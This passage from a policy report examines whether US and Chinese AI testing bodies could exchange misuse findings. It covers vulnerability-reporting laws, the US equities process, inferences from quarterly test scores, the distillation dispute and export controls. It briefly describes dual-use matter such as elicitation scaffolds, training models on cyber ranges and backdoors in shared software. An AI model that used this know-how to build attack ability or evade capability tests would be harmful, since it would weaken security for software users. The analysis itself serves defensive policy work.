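2. The finder tells the maker privately, either directly or through an official body that takes in reports.
3. The maker reproduces the flaw and writes a patch.
4. The finder and the maker agree on a publication date. If several makers use the same code, a coordinator may bring them together.
5. The maker releases the patch and announces the flaw.
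6. Users install the patch.

Japan has an official scheme for handling vulnerability reports. Under its guideline, *情報セキュリティ早期警戒パートナーシップガイドライン* (2022), one body receives reports and another handles coordination. The scheme received 19,859 reports between July 2004 and the end of 2025, according to its study group's annual report, *情報システム等の脆弱性情報の取扱いに関する研究会* (2026).

The American system is looser. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), written for the Atlantic Council think tank, describes nearly 300 organisations that can give a flaw a public identification number. The flaw then appears in a database run by NIST, CAISI's parent body. Nobody can force a company or researcher to report a flaw to these organisations. *Sleight of hand* cites a figure of just nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019.

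Repairs can take much longer than that. PHP's developers didn't have a fix ready until late October, and attacks began before they could announce it. The attackers may have found the flaw themselves, or somebody may have leaked it. If a tester tells another government about an unpatched flaw, more people know about it, so a leak becomes more likely, but the patch doesn't arrive any sooner.

### China's 2021 rules

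China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. They come from the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The lawyers Duan and Xie (2021) list the duties under the regulations in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. A company that makes hardware or software must check a flaw as soon as it learns of it, repair it promptly, and report it to the industry ministry's platform within two days. A company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

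People who look for flaws generally may not publish one before the product's maker has dealt with it. They may not exaggerate how serious a flaw is or release tools made for attacks, and they need police approval to publish flaws during major national events. They also may not give undisclosed information about a flaw to any overseas organisation or person except the product's maker.

This ban on telling foreigners is the biggest legal obstacle in China to sharing detailed cyber findings. A Chinese tester may tell Microsoft about a new flaw in Windows, but not CAISI. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, argues that the ban only blocks the trade in cyber weapons and leaves researchers free to warn foreign companies. He is right about the companies, but the ban applies equally to a foreign government's safety testers and to foreign arms dealers.

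Sources differ on who must report to the industry ministry. Duan and Xie say that the two-day duty applies to makers and that the rules only encourage outside individuals and organisations to report. According to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the duty also applies to network operators. Schneier reads the rules as covering anyone in China who finds a flaw.

Regulators may enforce the rules more strictly than the text requires. In 2021, they suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used program that Alibaba had not written. Cary and Del Rosso infer that researchers must also report flaws in other companies' code, and a Chinese AI tester would be wise to assume the same. Z.ai's decision to publish future findings through state databases suggests similar caution.

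### Do the reports reach Chinese intelligence?

The industry ministry passes reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. Cary and Del Rosso found that CNCERT/CC runs a vulnerability database and gives a group of technical partners access to reports. The partners include Beijing Topsec, a known military contractor, and the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

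The Ministry of State Security also collects flaws directly through its own database. The number of cybersecurity companies supporting it grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. A company in the top tier must submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the requirements for all the companies add up to at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Actual submissions could be higher, or lower if some companies fall short. Companies have an incentive to comply because the ministry offers money, honorary titles and better access to government contracts, according to Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline*.

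There is less direct evidence of what the ministry does with the flaws:

- Moriuchi and Ladd (2017), in *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, studied what the ministry's database published and when. Cary and Del Rosso take the analysis to show that the ministry likely passed serious flaws to its hacking teams and delayed publishing them. This was four years before the new rules.
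- In 2022, Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and called the new rules a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concludes that fears of stockpiling had "likely been realised". Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data doesn't make a trend.
- The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states outright that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. The commission advises Congress, and few American bodies are more critical of China.
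- Leaked chats from the Chinese company i-Soon mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

This is strong evidence that Chinese intelligence can get the reports and reasonable evidence that it uses some of them. However, the evidence does not trace any specific flaw from the industry ministry's platform to an attack.

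The system also overlaps with China's AI testing bodies. CAICT is one of four organisations that oversee the industry ministry's vulnerability platform, and the national emergency response centre helps lead the AI testers' new standards group. Both would be natural partners for CAISI in comparing methods, but they are poor recipients for details of an unpatched flaw.

### How China describes its own policy

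Chinese authorities describe collecting cyber threat data as defence. The state evaluation centre CNITSEC, which Western analysts attribute to the Ministry of State Security, runs a platform where companies pool signs of attacks. CNITSEC's charter for the platform, *国家网络威胁信息汇聚共享技术平台（CNTISP）企业参与章程*, gives the aim as finding attackers' traces early and building a "people's line of defence" in cyberspace.

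Cary and Del Rosso accept that the vulnerability platform probably helps defenders too. If security companies can see the reports, which isn't confirmed, they could write rules to detect an attack before a patch exists. The industry ministry also helps some companies repair their products.

Other evidence fits the defensive explanation less well. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems between 2018 and 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had told makers about such flaws, patches and public notices should have followed. At least one foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported flaws in its products to the ministry's platform but received no reports of flaws that others had found in them.

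Chinese officials worry about foreign attackers as well. In his September 2026 article, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned of "vulnerability industrialization" and said that some countries and organisations could find flaws quickly and in large numbers, Martin reports. Wang Lihong, an official at the internet regulator, said the models' ability to find flaws had overturned the traditional logic of cyber defence. Wang also accused unnamed countries of using misleading test reports to discredit other countries' AI, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Officials who think this may not welcome even a helpful American test report on flaws in Chinese software.

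### The American process

The US government also keeps some flaws secret. It decides which ones through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where an "equity" is an agency's stake in what happens to a flaw. The White House published the charter for this process, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017. Under the charter, the default is to tell the maker about a flaw unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

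An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to the process, and an Equities Review Board makes the final decision, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. Threatpost lists the CIA, the FBI and the Departments of State, Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce among the members. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks, runs the secretariat.

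The board weighs four groups of criteria. SiliconANGLE (2017) reports that it first considers how much of a threat the flaw poses and then whether the US government could use it. The board must also consider commercial interests and international relations, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017).

If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the government tells the maker within seven business days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). Instead of disclosing fully, the government can tell some organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, share the flaw with allies as classified information, limit its own use of the flaw, or inform the maker indirectly. Informing the maker indirectly could suit a flaw in a Chinese product, because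 a Chinese company might hesitate to install a fix on the US government's advice.

The charter exempts some flaws from the board's review. One exception covers flaws that security researchers discover, and it's not obvious whether CAISI's testers would count as security researchers. Another covers flaws that the government obtains under non-disclosure agreements. In Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that such agreements are reportedly very common. This exception could matter for AI tests if CAISI promises confidentiality to the company whose model it examines. The procedure for granting exceptions is classified, as Mozilla has complained, so outsiders can't check how often the government uses them.

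American companies and private researchers have no duty to report flaws to their government. China requires product makers to report them, so its government learns of many flaws that its own staff did not find.

### Why both governments want to keep some flaws

Both governments break into foreign computers, and a flaw that the maker doesn't know about is one of the best ways in. A government's interest in using such flaws for attack is called an offensive equity. Rob Joyce, who was the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, said the government had to guard flaws as carefully as the armed forces guard traditional weapons. The head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 called such flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses an Atlantic Council report that similarly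 suggests the United States needs to strengthen its own supply of exploits to stay competitive.

A government that tells its rival about a flaw loses a way into the rival's networks, and the loss is greatest for products used mainly by the rival. If CAISI found a flaw in office software that few people outside China run, the threat to Americans would be small and the intelligence value could be large. The case for disclosure would then be close to the weakest possible under the board's first two criteria. Chinese officials would be similarly tempted to withhold a flaw in software that American agencies use.

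### One flaw, day by day

Suppose that on a Monday, day 0, CAISI's testers find a flaw in a Chinese company's office software, and a Chinese laboratory finds a similar flaw in an American company's software. Each company needs nine days to write a patch, and the American board takes a week to vote for disclosure.

| Day | CAISI finds a flaw in a Chinese product | A Chinese laboratory finds a flaw in an American product |
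|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model finds the flaw | The model finds the flaw |
| 1 | CAISI confirms it and submits it to the equities process | The laboratory confirms it and tells the American maker, but may not tell CAISI |
| 3 | The board is still considering it | Deadline for the maker to report to China's industry ministry, if it does business in China |
| 8 | The board votes to disclose | The maker is still working on the patch |
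| 10 | The Chinese maker still doesn't know | The maker releases the patch, and CAISI reads about it with everyone else |
| 17 | CAISI tells the Chinese maker, seven business days after the vote | |
| 19 | Deadline for the maker to report to the industry ministry | |
| 26 | The maker releases the patch | |

In both cases the Chinese government could know about the flaw for a week or slightly more before the patch. If the repair took about two months, as it did for PHP, the government could know about the flaw for nearly that long. The laboratory might also report the flaw directly to the ministry on day 1, either because the rules encourage this or because its staff remember what happened to Alibaba.

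The US government would know about the first flaw from the beginning because its own testers found it, and it could use the flaw for 25 days. It would not learn about the second flaw early unless the American maker chose to disclose it to the government.

A private American tester could move faster than CAISI. US export rules exempt vulnerability disclosure, so the tester could tell the Chinese maker on day 1, and the patch could be out by day 10. A flaw in a Chinese product may therefore be fixed fastest if the US government is not involved.

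In both cases, neither government's testing body tells the other about the flaw before the patch. If CAISI had told CAICT on day 17, when it told the maker, Chinese officials might have known about the flaw two days earlier. Users would have gained nothing, because only the maker could write the patch.

### What companies do about Chinese recipients

Microsoft has had to decide how much to tell companies that may have to report to the Chinese government. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws so they can protect customers before the monthly updates come out. *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Microsoft limited what Chinese members received, after investigating whether a leak had led to a series of attacks on its SharePoint software. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing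 PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Microsoft stopped sending them proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, and now sends only general written descriptions.

The limits apply to members in any country that requires them to report flaws to the authorities. Microsoft gives these members general information six hours before it releases updates, while members without such a duty can move up to tiers that get guidance 24 hours or five days ahead. Applicants must tell Microsoft about any duty to report flaws to third parties.

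Six hours is much shorter than China's two-day deadline, so a member could comply with Chinese law and still report only after the patch was public. Even if it reported immediately, the authorities would have little time to use the flaw before the patch. An exchange between AI testers could copy this rule. Each side would declare its reporting duties in advance, and the sender would use them to decide how much detail to share and when. The drawback is that Chinese security companies have less time to prepare defenses for the people they protect, who had nothing to do with any leak.

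Anthropic excluded Chinese organisations from Project Glasswing, which it set up when it announced Mythos in April 2026 to help organisations strengthen their systems against the attacks that Mythos makes possible. By July, the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but MacCarthy and Schonander note that none was Chinese. Anthropic also refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander think access could help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they consider the idea too politically toxic in Washington to discuss.

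Chinese users still benefit when Glasswing members repair software used worldwide. The project does much less for products used mainly in China, such as WeChat, because it has no Chinese member to look for flaws in them. However, a Chinese member with access to Mythos might have had to report its findings to the industry ministry, and an attacker could have used the same access to find new flaws. Excluding Chinese members is a reasonable precaution for Anthropic, but it gives China another reason to build a comparable model.

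### Does AI make hoarding pointless?

A secret flaw is useful only until somebody else finds it. If outsiders have a 1% chance of finding it each month, the chance that it is still secret after a year is 0.99^12, or about 89%. If AI raised the monthly chance to 20%, that figure would fall to 0.8^12, or about 7%. A government that kept the flaw secret would then probably lose the use of it within the year, and would leave its own citizens exposed in the meantime. It would therefore give up much less by disclosing the flaw than it would at the 1% rate.

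These percentages are invented, but Che describes a real change in this direction, from zero-day "scarcity" to "abundance". He cites Google's incident response team, which found that criminals now exploit a new flaw on average seven days before the patch comes out. In *Robot Hacking Games*, a study of Chinese automated hacking contests, Cary (2021) expected that the technology, once fully developed, would let defenders patch flaws as quickly as anyone could find them. There would then be few unpatched flaws left to hoard.

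Patching still lags far behind discovery. A week after the PHP flaw became public, the United States had patched over a quarter of its exposed services and China only 4%, according to figures Che cites. An attacker targeting Chinese networks that week would probably not have needed a secret flaw, because the public one still worked on most exposed services. A government whose defenders are slow to patch therefore has a strong interest in hearing about flaws early, even from a rival.

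A shorter useful life may also lead governments to collect more flaws. Cary and Del Rosso compare flaws to raspberries, which "go bad fast", and conclude that a hacking agency constantly needs fresh ones. The Chinese security company QiAnXin reported in its *2025年中网络安全漏洞威胁态势研究报告* (2025) that attackers were turning published flaws into weapons faster than ever, while state-linked hacking groups were still enlarging their zero-day reserves. The report predates the strongest models of 2026, but it is evidence that faster discovery does not necessarily reduce hoarding.

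AI probably weakens the case for keeping a particular flaw for years, but not the case for maintaining a steady supply of new ones. It also makes slow decisions more harmful. A board that can consider a handful of flaws a month would struggle if a single test produced several hundred, and each week of delay would give criminals more time to find the same flaws.

### What testers can still exchange

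Most of the legal obstacles disappear once the maker has released a patch and announced the flaw, because China's ban on telling foreigners covers undisclosed information and the American process covers flaws that are not publicly known. Testers could then compare how the model found the flaw, how many attempts it needed and how much help it had from people. They should still leave out working exploit code, which attackers can use against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. In the PHP case, 96% of China's exposed services were still unpatched after the first week. China's rules also forbid providing tools made specifically for attacks.

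Scores on known flaws are easier to share because they reveal no flaw that a maker or a government doesn't already know about. Scores from discovery tests are probably safe to share too if the tester leaves out product names. A Chinese tester might still want legal advice before telling CAISI that a model had found 12 new flaws, since the rules don't clearly distinguish sharing a count from sharing the flaws themselves.

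The two sides could also exchange attack categories, such as finding a flaw in a browser, stealing passwords or moving from one machine to another. They would need a common list of these for a threat taxonomy anyway. These categories don't identify a specific product or flaw, so testers can share them without waiting for a patch.

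## What would a shared finding reveal about the sender's own models?

A rival may be able to learn how strong the sender's models are from a bare score, even if the score is useless to a criminal. The United States has more to lose from this, because its models lead on most published tests. Researchers studying the problem have mainly asked which kinds of safety work two rivals can do together without helping each other build better models.

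### Four risks of working with a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) names four risks of international cooperation on technical AI safety:

- Cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones.
- It could help the rival more than the leader and so shrink the lead.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. To estimate how much damage AI-enabled attacks could do to a country's networks, for instance, researchers may need to know a lot about those networks.
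- It could give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

The table gives their view of each risk in four areas of work.

| Risk | Verification mechanisms | Shared protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances AI everywhere | Unlikely in most cases | Not a risk if they set down known techniques | Possible, because general tools have many uses | Unlikely directly, but a hard test can become a target |
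| Helps the rival more | Avoidable if both sides check only known facts | Minimal if both sides already have the knowledge | Possible, but a large hidden advantage is less likely | Elicitation methods could be "particularly sensitive" |
| Exposes other secrets | Possible, such as details of hardware | Not necessarily | Depends on the infrastructure | Depends on the subject; possible for cyberattacks |
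| Lets a partner do harm | Possible through backdoors | Not directly, but a partner could skew the rules | Especially open to misuse | Limited for joint question sets, higher for joint testing |

Verification mechanisms are technical ways of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. They look suitable because the two sides can restrict the check to facts they both already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as those for reporting an incident. They mostly record what everyone involved already knows, so the main danger is political. Governments and companies tend to use standard-setting to promote their own interests.

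Bucknall and colleagues judge infrastructure and evaluations, which include misuse assessments, to be harder areas for cooperation than verification and protocols, but add that rivals need not avoid them. Within evaluations, they see less danger in research on the theory of testing, tests of harmless abilities, and sharing the software that runs tests, such as UK AISI's Inspect.

The framework covers joint research more than the exchange of results. Bucknall and colleagues discuss what a rival could do with a testing method, but not what it could infer from a series of scores. They also leave the benefits of each area to later research, so a high risk in their analysis doesn't mean an exchange would be a bad idea.

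### Dating a model's progress

Even one-word answers reveal a good deal if they arrive regularly. In this invented example, the two governments agree on three cyber tests, A, B and C, each harder than the last. At the end of every quarter, each government says only whether its country's best model, released or not, passes each test. The American answers are:

| Report date | Test A | Test B | Test C |
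|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | No | No | No |
| 30 June | Yes | No | No |
| 30 September | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers for test B are "no, no, yes". If they are true, an American model first passed B between 30 June and 30 September. Chinese officials now know the date to within three months, although nobody has told them the model's name, its score or how it works.

The answers for A and C can narrow the date further. If American models improve at a steady pace and the tests are evenly spaced in difficulty, the first pass on B falls halfway between the first passes on A and C. A model first passed A in the second quarter and C in the third, so the halfway point is between mid-May and mid-August. The answer for B was still "no" on 30 June, so the first pass on B must have come between then and mid-August, a period of about six weeks.

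Real progress is less even. If one new model passed B and C on the same day, the six-week estimate could be wrong, but the three-month one would still hold. A recipient could check the spacing of the tests by placing them on a scale like CAISI's.

The recipient can also compare the answers with public news. If an American company launched a much stronger model in August, the third report adds little. If no company launched anything that quarter, Chinese officials know that an American laboratory has an unreleased model that passes all three tests. This is probably the most valuable thing they could learn from the reports.

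Both sides would learn the size of the gap. Suppose China's first "yes" on test B comes on 31 March of the following year, after a "no" on 31 December. The Chinese lag is then at least three months (30 September to 31 December) and at most nine (30 June to 31 March). CAISI already publishes such estimates for released models, but the reports would extend them to unreleased ones. After two or three years, both governments could also see whether the gap was closing, and the leader might respond by pushing its developers to work faster.

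The dates are only as reliable as the testing. If the American testers used weak elicitation in June, the report would have recorded a "no" for a model that could already pass B. A government could also lie. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint research on verifiable audits, whose results outsiders can confirm, but until such methods work, the recipient has to trust each answer. Reporting less often or in broad bands would make the dates less precise, but it would also make the warnings less useful.

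### Methods and tests that a rival could reuse

Elicitation methods help anyone who learns them, because most work on more than one model. Some are simple enough for a developer to try the same day. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers now include this in the standing instructions for their reasoning models.

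According to the research UK AISI cites, such techniques can also substitute for extra computing power in training. This matters to Washington because the United States is trying to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that covers some overseas data centres serving companies headquartered in China. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An American official who supports these limits would not want a tester to share a method that partly offsets them.

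But UK AISI has already published a list of the main techniques, and CAISI names the scaffold it used on GLM-5.2. Testers would reveal little by telling a Chinese counterpart that they used a command line and kept the best of five answers. They would reveal more by sharing the exact design of a new and unusually good scaffold.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that developers could also use tests of how well a model helps with cyberattacks to train a model to give that help. A cyber range suits this because its software can automatically count how many steps of an attack the model completes. A developer could run its model on the range thousands of times and train it on the attempts that got furthest.

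A set of biology questions is probably a poorer training tool, because a model that memorises the answer key will score higher without necessarily becoming much better at rescuing a failed experiment. But the test then no longer measures what it did before, so it becomes less useful to the sender. CAISI's private PortBench test would lose much of its value in this way.

Keeping the questions private removes most, but not all, of this danger. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a good measure of a dangerous ability can guide someone trying to build that ability. A Chinese developer that could submit models to an American test as often as it liked could use the scores alone to choose between training methods. One score for each finished model would help it far less.

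### RAND's advice on engaging China

The RAND commentary, which dates from January 2025, before the current dialogue, supports contact with Chinese experts. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk management, incident reporting, how to define red lines and how to run a safety institute.

The main precedent is the permissive action link, a device that prevents the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the 1960s because an accidental launch would have endangered both countries. Earlier contact between experts made this easier, and a lack of contact later hindered similar sharing with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. RAND similarly worries that China might put safer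 but still unreliable AI models into military systems.

The precedent of permissive action links fits shared safety techniques better than shared findings. Early links were simple enough for the United States to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. A report that an unreleased model has passed a threshold is just as simple, but it reveals how capable the sender's model is.

RAND's technical examples go beyond testing. Research into the inner workings of models, done mainly to make them safer, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who can't buy the best chips. RAND accepts that there is some truth in the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most American secrets anyway, but replies that a lead of even a few months could be important, particularly if progress speeds up.

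By this reasoning, the two governments could safely negotiate what test B should measure and where to set the pass mark. The quarterly answers would be much more sensitive. RAND lists the definition of red lines among its nontechnical subjects but doesn't discuss telling the other side who has crossed them.

RAND also says the lack of an official Chinese safety institute need not deter the United States, because several Chinese institutions do similar work. That argument is reasonable for talks about risk management, but less so for sharing findings about unreleased American models.

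### The distillation dispute

American officials already accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory about the practice. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that the companies allegedly sent requests by several routes to get around restrictions and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

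China rejected the accusation the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry calling distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of "double standards" and threatened countermeasures, but also offered "constructive and professional discussions". Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports that the ministry had made a similar counter-accusation in July, after a White House official said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's best model.

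The ministry's reply doesn't address the whole complaint. The agencies object to how the companies got access, which the agencies say broke the American developers' terms of use. An American company that learns from a Chinese open-weight model is using something the model's developer chose to make available.

But the American account may exaggerate how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. CyberScoop quotes the advisory as calling distillation "the core" of their strategy. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's design. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly affect post-training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks. Flagship models also need large pretraining runs, which build a model's basic abilities and require a lot of computing power.

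A shared finding could be used to distil the sender's model only if it includes text the model wrote, such as transcripts, and not just a verdict or a score. Even with transcripts, the amounts would be small. The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures* reports that Anthropic told American lawmakers that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million interactions with its Claude models. The invented biological test described earlier would produce 1,500 answers, five to each of 300 questions, which is less than a ten-thousandth of that number.

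Those 1,500 answers would be unusually valuable, though, because the testers ran the model with its safeguards off. A transcript may also include the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI says it disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models, and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. The dispute is therefore a strong reason not to send China transcripts from closed American models, but a weak reason not to share an assessment's verdict.

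What a finding would reveal about the sender's models also affects the choice of recipient. Concordia AI has assessed models for DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the advisory names both companies. There is no evidence that Concordia would pass a confidential American finding to its clients, but an American agency would want a firm promise of confidentiality before sending one.

American officials sometimes describe the threat from distillation in ways that make test results with dates seem less sensitive. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios of the White House argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. Bessent said in September that Chinese companies "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If Kratsios and Bessent are right, Chinese developers need the outputs of American models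 far more than they need to know when an American model passed a test. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, however, argues that distillation lets Chinese laboratories close the gap that export controls are meant to protect.

### Do system cards already reveal most of this?

American developers publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. If these already contain the important findings, sending those findings to Beijing would reveal almost nothing new about the models.

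A Chinese official who received a "yes" about a released model would generally learn very little, because the companies have already warned publicly about help to novices. The same is true of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld, because CAISI has published scores for it.

System cards reveal less about timing, because companies usually publish them when they release the model. Suppose a model first passes test B on 15 July. If the company releases it with a system card on 1 September, the 30 September report adds nothing. If the company waits until 15 December, the report gives China about 11 weeks' notice. If the company never releases the model, the report may be the only official sign that it exists. RAND's point about a lead of a few months applies here.

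A fixed threshold also makes progress easier to follow. Developers choose their own tests and change them from one model to the next, so a Chinese analyst comparing several years of system cards would have to guess how much of any improvement was real. Repeating the same test every quarter would reduce that guesswork.

The argument from system cards is weakest for elicitation methods and private test sets, which developers often keep out of their public reports. A Chinese recipient could learn a lot about a model from those methods and test sets, even if the model has been on sale for months.

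Chinese developers publish much less, as the SemiAnalysis count showed. If both sides agreed to exchange the results of their companies' own tests on released models, the United States would mostly send results already published, while China would send results that few outsiders had seen. CAISI can measure some of this itself by downloading the Chinese models, but it can't see what the developers found before release. Chinese officials might well refuse such a deal unless it also covered unreleased American models.

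## When does telling a Chinese tester something count as an export?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main American rules on sending civilian goods, software and technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is part of the Commerce Department like CAISI, administers them. Emailing a file to Shanghai can count as an export under these rules, and so can talking to a Chinese citizen in California. Most summary findings about misuse probably fall outside the EAR, but private exchanges about methods can fall within them.

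### Technology, release and deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the part of the EAR that sets their scope, exempts nearly all information that doesn't count as "technology". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the statutory definition of technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, software or other technology.

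A verdict or a score will rarely meet this definition. Nobody needs to know that a model completed 13 of 20 steps in a simulated attack in order to build or use anything. The design of a scaffold is more likely to meet it, because another tester could use the design to build software that improves a model's performance. The scaffold's code is software, which the EAR also cover. A transcript could contain technology if the model explained how to develop a controlled hacking tool.

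The two main ways to export technology are to send or carry it out of the United States by any means, including email, and to make a deemed export, which is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats a deemed export as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a Chinese-born researcher who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals".

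A release happens when an inspection or a spoken or written exchange reveals the technology to a foreign person. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. A tester in California could therefore let a Chinese visitor run a compiled test program without making a deemed export, but showing the visitor the program's source code might count as one. Emailing either version to Shanghai would be an ordinary export.

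Many exports need no licence. BIS lists the items it controls most closely on the Commerce Control List and labels everything else subject to the EAR as EAR99. An EAR99 item can often go to China without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use triggers a separate requirement.

### Published findings and fundamental research

Unclassified technology and software are no longer subject to the EAR once anyone can get them and pass them on without restriction. Posting a report on an open website is enough. The exclusion also covers sending a draft to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, the organisers of an open conference or researchers doing fundamental research, if its authors intend to publish it.

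The EAR define fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology that comes out of such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. A federal agency may review its own scientists' work before publication without ending the exclusion, so CAISI's research can qualify.

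The exclusion ends when a researcher or company decides to keep the results private, and the EAR then apply to any technology in them. Publishing a method to the whole world is therefore legally simpler than showing it to one careful Chinese tester. This most affects the Frontier Model Forum's middle tier, for trusted networks, because it consists of details that developers have chosen not to publish. A tester who withholds a method to keep it from criminals may also make it harder to share with a foreign government that has the same concern.

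A less obvious exclusion covers work on standards. Technology and software released to develop a standard are outside the EAR if the standard is or will be public and the items are EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. A few other items, mostly for encryption, also qualify. The definition of a standard is broad enough to include procedures for checking whether a product conforms to one. American and Chinese testers could probably use this exclusion to write a common test procedure, perhaps with the Chinese standards group that Zhou Bowen chairs, but they couldn't use it to exchange more tightly controlled technology.

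### Pathogens, hacking tools and listed recipients

The Commerce Control List includes some technology because of what people could do with it, and the relevant entries in biology cover dangerous pathogens and toxins. An answer key for questions about general laboratory work would rarely be a problem, particularly if the answers are already in textbooks, but a transcript in which a model solves an unpublished problem in producing a listed pathogen could well need a licence.

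For cyber testers, the relevant entries concern intrusion software, which is made to break into computers. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure would probably not cover a tester who sent a working exploit to a Chinese laboratory so they could compare their models' scores, because that would not help fix a flaw.

Other rules apply to people rather than items. They limit what US citizens and other "U.S. persons" can do, anywhere in the world, to support biological or chemical weapons or certain military-intelligence users. An American who knowingly helped a weapons programme could break these rules even if all the information came from published papers. The State Department suspects Chinese military medical institutions of research with possible weapons uses, so an American biologist has good reason to ask who a Chinese partner works with.

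BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and sending them something can require a licence even if sending it to anyone else would not. Before sharing anything private, an American tester should check the list for both Z.ai and its other name, Zhipu. The tester should also check for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is easy to confuse with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the developer of ForesightSafety Bench.

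An institute's owners may matter as well. A rule published in the Federal Register (2025) suspended licence requirements for affiliates of certain listed organisations for one year, with the requirements due to resume on 10 November 2026. If they resumed on time, a tester can't rely on a search for the institute's name alone.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to the use of an AI model for the first time. The controls covered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes Fable 5 as the version with safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to fewer customers.

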